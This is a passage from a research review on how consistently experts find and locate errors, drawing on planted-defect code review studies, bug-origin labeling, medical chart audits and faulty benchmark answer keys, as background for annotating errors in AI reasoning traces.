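The code doesn't remove the need for expert readers either. According to a passage of the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. A referee who skipped the written proof because the code existed would miss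 any error in the part the computer hadn't checked.

These cases don't show how often two referees would agree. The regrading by Schmitt and colleagues is better evidence, since their experts often disagreed about whether an AI-written proof contained incorrect logic. With only one report per paper, as is usual, no one would have noticed those disagreements.

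## Code review and planted-defect experiments

Software researchers have measured how often readers miss known errors since at least the 1980s. They plant defects in a program, or record the mistakes its author made, and count how many a reader finds. Tests and users also often expose errors that reviewers missed. According to *RippleGUItester* (2026), 12.2 percent of 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser between 2019 and the end of 2024 introduced bugs, despite review and testing.

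### Readers and known defects

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four small programs with 34 known faults in total. Thirty-two professional programmers and 42 advanced students each worked on three of the programs, using a different method for each. The three methods were reading the code and comparing it with a description of what the program should do, running the program on inputs chosen from that description, and running it on inputs chosen from the code.

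The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing, which raised the share of faults they found by 16 percentage points. The students found no more by reading than by testing from the description. Individual results varied widely, and years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found.

The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Their estimates correlated with the true share at 0.79 after reading the program, but did not correlate with it after testing from the description. This is a reason to record annotators' confidence, although these readers followed a strict method, working out what each part of the program did before comparing it with the description.

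Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. Without telling the participants, the researchers had planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. One defect denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation promised it to levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" command that made the program multiply two shipping rates together when charging British customers. The file with the discount defect came first for about half of the participants and last for the rest.

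Both defects are simple, but only 52 participants found the discount defect and 50 found the shipping defect. Twenty-six found both and 30 found neither, for an average of 0.96 defects per participant. These counts also show how participants would have done at locating the first error if each had marked the earliest planted defect they noticed.

| Mark | Discount defect first (56 people) | Shipping defect first (50 people) |
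|---|---|---|
| the true first defect | 34 | 26 |
| the later defect | 9 | 7 |
| no error | 13 | 17 |

In this task, 72 percent of participants would have detected an error, but only 57 percent would have marked the first one. Two people who saw the files in the same order would have given the same answer 42 percent of the time, and that shared answer would have been right 77 percent of the time. In the earlier model, which spread mistakes evenly over ten steps, shared answers were right 97 percent of the time at almost the same level of agreement. Shared answers were less reliable here because participants had only two ways to be wrong, so their mistakes often coincided.

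Real reviewers may do worse than the study's participants, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. A longer trace also has more places for a false alarm, which would lower agreement without making that agreement less trustworthy.

When 30 developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may come from how readily they report a problem, as with strict and lenient readers of proofs.

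### Early and late files

Participants in Fregnan's experiment found the discount defect 61 percent of the time when its file came first and 36 percent when it came last. For the shipping defect, the figures were 52 and 43 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. But about three-quarters of them thought a defect's position had not affected whether they found it.

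The same researchers found that later files also received fewer comments in real reviews on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 reviewed changes and found that bug fixes made after the review involved 56.7 percent of the files in first position and 61.5 percent of those in 30th. This is weak evidence that reviewers missed more bugs in later files. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so different positions may contain different kinds of files, and a bug fix can involve a file without correcting anything the reviewers missed. Files with more comments were no less likely to need fixes after the review, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code.

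### Estimating how many defects remain

Outside experiments, nobody knows how many defects a program contains. Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12. If that reviewer also found half of all the defects, the total is 20. In general,

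estimated total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) / finds in common

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four defects remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 5 defects in common it would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

The method assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to find a defect the first one missed as one the first one found. This seems reasonable for Fregnan's two defects, which were about equally hard to find. For an average pair of participants, the formula gives a total of about 1.9 defects, close to the true total of two.

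The assumption fails when some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose a program has 20 easy defects that each of two reviewers finds 70 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones that each finds 10 percent of the time. Each reviewer finds 16 on average, with 10 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 26 instead of the true 40. Together the reviewers find 22, so they would think they had missed about four defects when they had missed 18.

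Defects can be hard to find because they require specialist knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Other functions broke an industry convention, such as by calculating insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year. A panel of four models found between 0 and 100 percent of these bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Two reviewers who don't know a convention will both miss the bug, and the overlap between their findings won't reveal it.

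The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the first half of a program and the other on the second, they will find few defects in common even if they find nearly everything between them.

Annotators who stop at the first error don't produce the lists that this method needs. The method could still estimate how many traces in a collection are flawed if someone first removes the false alarms. If two annotators correctly identify 12 and 10 flawed traces, with 6 in common, the estimate is again 20. The estimate would be too low if some traces had errors that neither annotator was likely to notice.

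### Errors planted in manuscripts

Schroter and colleagues ran a similar experiment on peer review in medicine. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Each paper was reviewed by between 418 and 522 people, who found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* adds that the papers reported clinical trials and that the journal had invited 607 reviewers.

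Reviewers this unreliable can still often detect that a paper is flawed. If each reviewer had an independent 29 percent chance of noticing each major error, 95 percent would notice at least one. But only 29 percent would notice the first error, and two reviewers who each marked the earliest error they noticed would agree only about 17 percent of the time. The 95 percent is probably too high, because the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 on one paper, compared with about 1.4 in this model. That suggests some reviewers were much more thorough than others.

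The experiment may also understate what the reviewers could have found. A reviewer who has found one reason to reject a paper has little incentive to list other problems, whereas an annotator is explicitly told to look for the first error.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied too much between trials to rule out a benefit, and report quality isn't the same as the number of errors found.

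### Bugs and maintainability

Most of what code reviewers report would not make a program fail. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) sorted the findings of nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews into two groups. Functional defects may cause a failure, while "evolvability" defects, such as uninformative variable names, make code harder to understand or change. Evolvability defects made up 77 percent of the industrial findings and 85 percent of the student findings, excluding false alarms.

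*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review and found that about three-quarters concerned maintainability. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that developers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected.

Mäntylä and Lassenius also describe an earlier study by Siy and Votta in which 60 percent of findings concerned evolvability, 18 percent were functional defects and 22 percent were false alarms. A finding was therefore slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a functional defect. If people marked the first thing they would normally comment on, most marks would not concern correctness, so annotation rules need to separate errors from style.

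Classifying a defect is easier than finding one. Mäntylä and Lassenius each classified the same 95 defects and agreed on 82 percent, with a kappa of 0.79. Reviewers had already found these defects, so the agreement doesn't show whether two reviewers would have found the same ones.

### Which lines fix a bug

Locating a bug in software often starts from its fix, but the commit (a recorded set of changes) that contains the fix usually contains other changes too. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had researchers label every changed line in the fixes for 2,328 bugs, almost 290,000 lines. Four people independently decided whether each line helped fix the bug or did something else, such as reorganizing code without changing what it does. A label counted if at least three agreed.

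Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.67. Participants failed to reach consensus on 8.9 percent of all lines and on 14.3 percent of lines in production code, which excludes tests and examples. But the lines without consensus were spread across many fixes, so only 71 percent of commits had consensus on every line.

Herbold and colleagues also tested whether carelessness could explain the disagreements. Using lines on which three people agreed and one differed, they estimated that each person mislabels a line of production code by accident 9 percent of the time. Two of four people would then slip on the same line with probability

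6 × 0.09² × 0.91² ≈ 0.04

Accidents alone would therefore leave about 4 percent of lines without consensus, far below the 14.3 percent observed. Even 4 percent is probably too high, since some of the lone dissenters will have had a real reason to disagree. Most disputes were about whether a line belonged to the fix, reorganized the code or made an unrelated improvement, and more careful reading would not settle many of these.

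### Which change introduced it

The closest software counterpart to a first error is the commit that introduced a bug. Researchers often look for it with an algorithm called SZZ, which takes the lines changed by a fix and finds the commits that had last changed them. To test such algorithms, researchers used to label the introducing commits themselves, but Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, objected that outsiders don't always know a project well enough. They searched 19.6 million commits for messages in which the developer who fixed a bug named the commit that had introduced it, and kept 1,930 after checking the messages by hand.

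Some of these labels are wrong, even though they come from experts who know the code directly. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), Kondo, Kondo and colleagues removed clues to the answer from the developers' messages, then gave 79 of the Java bugs to Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Two researchers investigated each of the 22 cases in which the agent disagreed with the developer's label.

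| Result of the investigation | Cases |
|---|---|
| the agent was wrong | 6 |
| the developer's label was wrong | 7 |
| the label was ambiguous or incomplete | 9 |

In one of the seven cases, the bug affected Android, but the commit the developer named changed only iPhone code. The right answer was the commit immediately before it. In four of the nine ambiguous cases, an earlier commit contained a hidden flaw that did no harm until a later commit used the code differently. Developers could reasonably blame either commit, just as annotators may choose either an early error or the decisive one.

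At least 9 percent of the 79 labels were wrong, and another 11 percent were ambiguous or incomplete. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers didn't search for other possible commits when the agent and the developer agreed.

Kondo and colleagues then corrected four labels, removed 12 cases and rescored the agent's original answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of labeled commits it found, rose from 0.771 to 0.938. The increase overstates the effect of bad labels, because they changed or removed only cases on which the agent had lost credit. But the best competing method's score also rose, from 0.696 to 0.826.

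Some bugs have no introducing commit. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) gives the example of a program that stops working when its host system upgrades a library the program depends on. Any commit a developer named as the source of such a bug would be misleading.

*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) avoids uncertain labels by constructing code histories with known answers. It has 279 scenarios and compares each algorithm with 26 crude rules, such as always choosing the second commit. These comparisons matter because an algorithm can score well by exploiting a pattern in where the errors occur. A test of first-error labels needs a similar check if, for example, most of its planted errors are at step 3.

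### AI-written code

No experiment seems to have measured yet how many planted defects people find in AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on practitioners' writing on the subject, which can suggest explanations but can't provide a detection rate.

Results from human-written code may not carry over to AI-generated code, because the defects differ. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared code from human programmers and three language models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, with fewer maintainability problems but more high-risk security vulnerabilities. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that studies most often reported functional bugs and bugs that make a program unstable. If newer models follow the same pattern, the maintainability comments that dominate ordinary reviews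 will be less useful, and reviewers may trust code because it looks tidy.

People also increasingly judge errors that an AI has already reported. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers, some of which reported problems in the papers' code. One scientist said a human reviewer would not have opened the code. Another thought an AI's objection was correct but hadn't read all the code, so couldn't rule out that the missing check was elsewhere. A third used Claude Code to verify two objections, one of which came from a Claude model. Approval reached this way is weaker evidence than a second person's independent reading.

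### Running code and reading reasoning

Programmers can settle some disagreements by running the code. In the four cases with a hidden flaw, Kondo and colleagues ran the same test at several points in the code's history. It passed before the commit that exposed the flaw, failed after it and passed again after the fix. This shows when the program's behavior changed, but people still have to decide whether to blame that commit or the earlier one that created the flaw.

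People also miss faults when they run the program. In Basili and Selby's experiment, testers reported only about 70 percent of the faults that were visible in the output of their own tests.

Most reasoning traces have no equivalent test. A program can recheck a multiplication, but not whether a physical approximation is justified.

The effect of file order may not apply to traces. Fregnan and colleagues deliberately kept the two defective files unrelated, whereas steps in a trace depend on one another. A reader who overlooks an error at step 3 may notice a contradiction at step 9 and go back. But many traces are much longer than five files of about 50 lines, so attention has more time to fade.

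Planting an error in a reasoning trace is harder than planting one in a program. A defect in one file can leave the others unchanged, but if a researcher alters step 3 of a solution, the later steps have to follow from the altered version. Otherwise, the mismatch between steps 3 and 4 will reveal where the error is. The researcher also has to be sure that steps 1 and 2 are correct, because a mistake there would make the planted error the second one.

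## Medical chart audits

Hospitals had experts look for what went wrong in long records decades before anyone annotated AI traces. In a chart audit, reviewers read a patient's medical record after treatment and judge whether the care harmed the patient. Like trace annotators, they often know the outcome and have to work out whether something went wrong earlier, possibly many pages before its effects appear. Researchers have repeated several audits from scratch and published how much the verdicts changed.

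### How an audit works

Many audits follow the method of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, described in *Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, 1991). Trained nurses and records analysts first screened each record for warning signs, now usually called triggers, such as an unplanned readmission or an infection that began in the hospital. Two physicians then independently read each flagged record and rated, from 0 to 6, their confidence that an adverse event had occurred. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. It can occur without a mistake, as when a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted.

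In many later audits, reviewers therefore also judge whether the event was preventable, often on a six-point scale. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a clinical trial, uses a version from a Canadian audit in which 1 means virtually no evidence of preventability and 6 means virtually certain evidence. Ratings of 3 and 4 are both "close calls", just below and just above even odds. Events rated 4 or more usually count as preventable, so ratings of 3 and 4 from two reviewers count as a disagreement, but ratings of 4 and 6 do not.

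The cut-off also affects how many adverse events an audit finds. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) compared eight large audits covering 74,485 records. The share of patients with an adverse event ranged from 3.2 to 16.6 percent. In two audits, reviewers attributed an event to medical care if they scored causation at least 2 out of 6, and the reported rates were 12.9 and 16.6 percent. Four audits required a score of at least 4 and reported rates of 3.2 to 10.8 percent. The audits also covered different countries and periods of care, so the cut-off probably explains only part of the difference. Seven of the eight audits reported agreement between reviewers, with kappas (agreement beyond chance) from 0.40 to 0.76.

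### Fifty records reviewed again

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, tested an audit committee at a Dutch university hospital that reviews the records of patients who died there. After nurses flag a record, a committee member from the relevant specialty reads it and presents it at a meeting of at least four members. The committee consults the treating physicians, then decides whether an adverse event occurred, whether it was preventable and whether it contributed to the death.

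The committee reviewed 50 randomly chosen records a second time without access to its earlier verdicts. It found an adverse event in 25 of them the first time and in 28 the second, with 22 events in common. The two verdicts on whether there was an event matched for 41 of the 50 records, a kappa of 0.64.

The committee's judgments of preventability were much less stable, matching for 15 of 23 events (a kappa of 0.32). The paper doesn't explain why this comparison has 23 events when only 22 were the same. The committee judged 17 of these events preventable the first time but only 11 the second. It judged 18 preventable at least once, but only 10 both times.

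Klein and colleagues then separated the records that the same specialist presented both times from those that a different specialist presented the second time.

| Judgment | Same specialist | Different specialist |
|---|---|---|
| whether there was an adverse event | 81% of 31 records, kappa 0.61 | 84% of 19 records, kappa 0.66 |
| whether the event was preventable | 83% of 12 events, kappa 0.64 | 45% of 11 events, kappa 0.03 |

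The paper gives 57 percent where the table has 83 percent, but the paper's other counts imply 10 matches out of 12, which is 83 percent. That result is also consistent with the kappa of 0.64.

Changing the presenter did not affect whether the committee found an adverse event, but agreement between the committee's own judgments of preventability fell to chance level. With only 23 events, even a difference this large could be due to chance. If the difference is real, group discussion did little to correct for the views of the presenter, the only person who had studied the record.

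Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of a preventable event. They counted an event as preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it. Nearly any event meets this definition if reviewers are free to imagine any measure they like. The definition of a decisive error in an agent run has the same weakness.

The two rounds together found 31 adverse events, and the capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of 25 × 28 / 22, or about 32. The formula assumes independent searches, but the same committee did both, so the estimate is weak evidence that the committee missed almost nothing. Klein and colleagues say there is no evidence that record review finds every adverse event.

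### Discussion between reviewers

Most audits settle disagreements by discussion, which can raise agreement greatly. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016), interviewers telephoned 1,347 patients a month after they left a Canadian hospital. About a third reported a new or worse symptom or some other problem. Two physicians from a group of three then read each of 369 cases, using the interview and the hospital's discharge summary, and judged whether medical care had caused the problem.

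| Pair of reviewers | Cases | Before re-rating | After re-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 96 | 65.3%, kappa 0.30 | 87.3%, kappa 0.62 |
| 2 and 3 | 103 | 75.2%, kappa 0.33 | 85.5%, kappa 0.76 |
| 1 and 3 | 170 | 52.4%, kappa 0.14 | 85.2%, kappa 0.67 |

The kappa of 0.76 is probably an error, because reviewers who agree on 85.5 percent of yes-or-no questions can't have a kappa above about 0.72. The improvement is still large, but the reviewers still disagreed on 30 cases after meeting, and a third reviewer decided those. The final count was 29 adverse events, 21 of which both original reviewers had clearly supported.

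We can't tell from these figures whether discussion made reviewers more accurate or only made them agree more. If it made them more accurate, pairs who discussed the same record separately should also agree more with each other afterward. Klein and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Hofer and others that tested this. Thirteen physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients with dangerous laboratory results and judged how far medical care had caused those results. Discussion raised reliability within pairs from 0.46 to 0.71, but between pairs only from 0.36 to 0.40. Most of the added agreement within pairs therefore did not extend to other pairs.

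A Dutch audit of drug-related harm shows a similar difference between teams. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues, 2013), a physician and a pharmacist read 250 patients' records separately, then met to agree on a final list. They found 118 harmful events, about half of which only one of them had noticed before the meeting. When the pair reviewed 25 of the records again a year later, their kappa with their earlier verdicts was 0.74. A second physician and pharmacist, trained in the same method, reviewed almost the same 25 records, and their kappa with the first pair was 0.24. The first pair may have remembered some of their earlier verdicts, but a year is a long time to remember the details of 25 charts.

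Discussion helps when one reviewer has overlooked something. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013) had two teams use different audit methods on the same 350 records from a Swedish orthopedic department. When physicians on the same team read the same case, they agreed on whether care had caused the harm 93 percent of the time in one team and 88 percent in the other. But the first team found 151 adverse events and the second found 99. When the second team's physicians examined 43 events that their team had not identified, they accepted 38. The second team was more likely to miss events because it had less experience of orthopedics and a limit of 20 minutes per record for the first screening.

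Some of the 38 may reflect deference, since accepting a colleague's finding is easier than making it independently. But a colleague can point to a wound infection in a patient's notes. Whether a different decision would have prevented the infection is harder to settle by pointing to the notes, so discussing it may mostly transfer one person's opinion to another. An annotation project could accept a changed label when a colleague has pointed out a specific error, and keep both labels when the dispute is about standards.

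Recent audits still report both independent agreement and agreement after discussion. Gutierrez‐Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2026), in *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement*, examined 3,354 hospital stays in three Mexican hospitals. One physician did both the screening and the detailed review, and found at least one adverse event in 36.6 percent of stays. A nurse independently checked only 35 records, so about 99 percent of the verdicts depend on one reader. The nurse agreed with the physician on 30 of the 35, a kappa of 0.59. They then discussed the other five and agreed on all 35. Only the agreement before discussion measures reliability, and with so few records the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent.

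### Overcounting rare events

Audits often produce a rate, such as the share of deaths that better care would have prevented. When the event being counted is rare, random disagreements between reviewers don't cancel out, even in a large sample.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer recognizes 70 percent of those but wrongly calls 10 percent of the others preventable. The reviewer reports 35 real cases and 95 false ones, or 130 in all, which is 2.6 times the true number. The false cases outnumber the real ones because so few of the deaths were preventable. If 500 of the deaths had been preventable, the same reviewer would have reported 350 real cases and 50 false ones, or 400 in all, which is fewer than the true number.

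If three such reviewers err independently, their majority vote would report about 39 real cases and 27 false ones, for a total of 66, which is much closer to 50. But this estimate assumes that all the unpreventable deaths are equally easy to judge. If a fifth of them are toss-ups and the rest are obvious, each reviewer still has a 10 percent rate of false alarms, but the majority will wrongly blame the care in 95 of the unpreventable deaths. The vote then reports 134 preventable deaths, so adding reviewers has not made the count more accurate.

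Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) used simulations based on published audits to estimate this error. A majority vote of three reviewers could overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50 to 100 percent, compared with a reliable measure such as the combined verdict of 50 reviewers. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below 20 percent and reviewers agree only poorly or moderately. Statistical corrections can remove much of the error without requiring dozens of reviews per death.

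Physicians who review the same chart commonly disagree about whether an adverse event occurred. Localio and colleagues, in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), analyzed 7,533 records from New York hospitals that two physicians had reviewed independently. Both physicians found an adverse event in 10 percent of cases, but they disagreed completely about whether there had been one in another 12.9 percent. An audit that required both reviewers to find an event would report a rate of 10 percent, while one that required only one reviewer to do so would report at least 23 percent. Even if the physicians had agreed on all the other cases, their kappa would have been only about 0.53. After adjustment for the records they had read, individual physicians found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9 to 43.7 percent of records. More experienced reviewers tended to agree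 more.

The number of reviewers varies too. Among the audits that de Vries and colleagues compared, Brennan's had two physicians review each flagged record, while Thomas and others used one in their audit of 14,700 records from 28 American hospitals. Agreement between reviewers had a kappa of 0.40, so Thomas's 3.2 percent rate might have changed considerably if a second physician had read every flagged record. Whether it rose or fell would depend on how the audit combined the verdicts.

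According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, reviewers in Hayward and Hofer's 2001 study examined 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American veterans. They rated 22.7 percent as possibly preventable and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable, much as earlier studies had. But when one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others usually disagreed. Hayward and Hofer estimated that medical errors caused 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year nationally, well below an influential earlier estimate by the Institute of Medicine.

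Unreliable reviews explain only part of the reduction, because Hayward and Hofer also asked how many of the patients would otherwise have lived for another three months. A reply in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) objected that the reviewers may have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that the problem was smaller than people said. It also noted that their 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in the Harvard study. That similarity is weak support for either figure, since two audits with equally unreliable reviews can overcount by similar amounts.

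A fixed cut-off can distort the count of preventable deaths even when reviewers agree perfectly. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, imagine 100 deaths that each had a 60 percent chance of being preventable. About 60 would be preventable, but an audit that counts every death above 50 percent would count all 100. If each had a 20 percent chance, about 20 would be preventable and the audit would count none. Abel and Lyratzopoulos recommend averaging the reviewers' probabilities rather than applying a cut-off.

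More reviews per case also help, but researchers disagree on how many are enough. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, used a statistical model to combine several ratings of each case, and Okoniewska and colleagues report that this line of work recommends at least three reviewers with similar training. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* instead advises basing the number on the precision an audit needs. Even with a statistical model, the results can remain inconclusive. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* used one with several reviewers per death, but the reviewers disagreed so much that it remained unclear whether the "possibly preventable" deaths were preventable at all.

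Counts of right answers reached through flawed reasoning have the same problem on easy questions. Such flaws are rare on those questions, and the two raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues seldom agreed on them.

### Knowing that the patient was harmed

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable to people who already know it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested its effect on reviewers, using 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anesthesia. They made a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, to judge whether the care was appropriate.

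When Caplan and colleagues changed the injury in a case from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers' ratings that called the care "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points. When they made the opposite change, it rose by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. This result is larger than most evidence on chart review, and cleaner, because the care was identical and only the outcome differed. The supervisors of trainee doctors in van Sassen's experiment also tended to let the outcome affect their judgment.

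Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not be enough. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles as better when the result was good, even though they had all the information the decision maker had. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they did.

A shared bias can raise agreement between experts. In *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit*, two experts working separately agreed very strongly about whether errors had contributed to patients' deaths. Both knew that the patients had died, which could have biased them in the same direction, according to the paper.

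Consistent verdicts can also be unrelated to the quality of care. Ryder, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality*, found that peer review results at American veterans' hospitals correlated strongly with the previous year's results but not with the hospitals' quality measures. One possible explanation is that some hospitals have stricter reviewers than others. But peer review examines individual cases and the quality measures describe whole hospitals, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence about whether any one verdict was right.

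Knowing the outcome is more useful to someone checking a mathematical solution than to a chart auditor. A patient can die after flawless care, but if the answer key is right, a wrong final answer proves that the solution contains an error or a gap. An annotator who sees a wrong answer is therefore justified in being more suspicious of the solution as a whole. The answer alone doesn't show which step failed, though, and the AI monitors that received false answer keys often blamed a sound step in the middle.

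### The first missed chance to diagnose

The closest medical equivalent of a first error is the first visit at which a doctor could have made a diagnosis but didn't. Suppose a smoker sees a doctor in January about a cough and goes home with cough medicine. In March the cough is worse and an X-ray shows a shadow on the lung, but nobody orders a follow-up scan. In June the patient coughs up blood, and a scan finds cancer.

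One reviewer may place the first error in January, because a smoker with a cough should have had an X-ray. Another may place it in March, when the record first contained specific evidence of cancer. These reviewers have read the same facts but disagree about what a careful doctor would have done. A third may ask when treatment could still have saved the patient, which is closer to looking for the decisive error. Knowing about the cancer also makes the January cough seem more significant than it would have at the time.

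Few figures exist on how often chart reviewers agree about where the first error occurred. In some audits of missed diagnoses, reviewers start from a primary care visit that preceded an unexpected hospital admission and judge whether the doctor missed something at that visit. Because the visit is chosen for them, these audits don't show whether reviewers would have chosen the same one themselves.

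The closest measure in Klein's study to agreement on an error's location is agreement on an event's cause. When the committee judged an event preventable, it also picked the cause from a standard list. It picked a cause in both rounds for nine events, and the causes matched for 78 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.5. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 1, so the result provides almost no evidence of reliability. The category of cause also doesn't show where in the record the error occurred.

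Localio and colleagues provide better evidence that physicians have trouble agreeing on missed diagnoses, even when they don't have to date them. The physicians in their study agreed most about wound infections and least about harm from a failure to diagnose or treat. Charts usually record an infection but not a test that nobody ordered. Annotators have the same difficulty when a proof omits a case.

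### Differences between charts and traces

Most medical chart audits start from harm, so they would not count a nurse's error in giving the wrong drug if the patient was not injured. Under the usual rule for first errors, an annotator would mark the equivalent mistake in a reasoning trace even if it had no effect on the answer. Judging whether harm was preventable is therefore closer to judging which step was decisive, and the low kappas for preventability are a poor guide to how well people can agree on an algebra mistake.

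A chart is also an incomplete account of what happened. If the notes did not document any harm, Gutierrez‐Mendoza and colleagues did not count an adverse event, even when the patient's outcome strongly suggested one. But a written solution contains the whole argument the annotator has to judge, even if it doesn't show everything the model computed.

Doctors have to act on incomplete information, so a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Agents also act on incomplete information, so their runs are more like medical charts than deductions, whose validity doesn't depend on what happens later. If an agent books a sensible flight and the airline cancels it an hour later, the booking was not an error, but a reviewer who knows about the cancellation may find it hard to judge the booking fairly.

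## Testing the labels and using them to train or score overseers

### Audits of existing labels

Hardly anyone has repeated the annotation of AI solutions, as hospitals have done with their chart audits. No published study seems to have had new experts relabel a sample of ProcessBench, PRM800K or Hard2Verify. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes the closest thing for PRM800K, a filter in which a language model judged each step's mathematics and its consistency with earlier steps. The researchers then dropped steps that people had marked wrong but in which the model found no fault. This removes some human mistakes, but it also removes real errors that were too subtle for the model to detect.

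Investigations in other fields suggest that a proper audit would find wrong labels. When Kondo and colleagues investigated disagreements between an AI agent and developers about the source of a bug, the agent was right about as often as the developers. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, for the five most accurate models, 31 to 37 percent of apparent errors were on images that AI judges considered mislabeled. The judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, so the true share may be higher.

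Wrong labels matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 percent of labels are wrong and a model's mistakes fall on other traces. If the model is wrong on 30 percent of traces, wrong labels cause one in seven of its disagreements with the labels. If it is wrong on 5 percent, they cause half.

### Faulty answer keys

Auditors have paid more attention to answer keys, which most annotation projects give to their experts. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam ran a bug bounty until March 2025 and, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, removed every correctly flagged error, but many faulty answers remained. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 faulty answers. They had to correct the answers to 14 of the 79 questions in their main study.

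FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 percent had wrong or misleading answers. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The exam's makers later put the error rate at about 18 percent.

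Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the accompanying solution, and an uncertain answer may be right, so the nearly three-quarters of questions that were revised or left uncertain can't all be counted as having wrong answers. One question with a wrong answer described a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word, and asked how often words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer key gave a rate below 100% because of small numerical differences between hardware operations, but in theory the model accepts every word.

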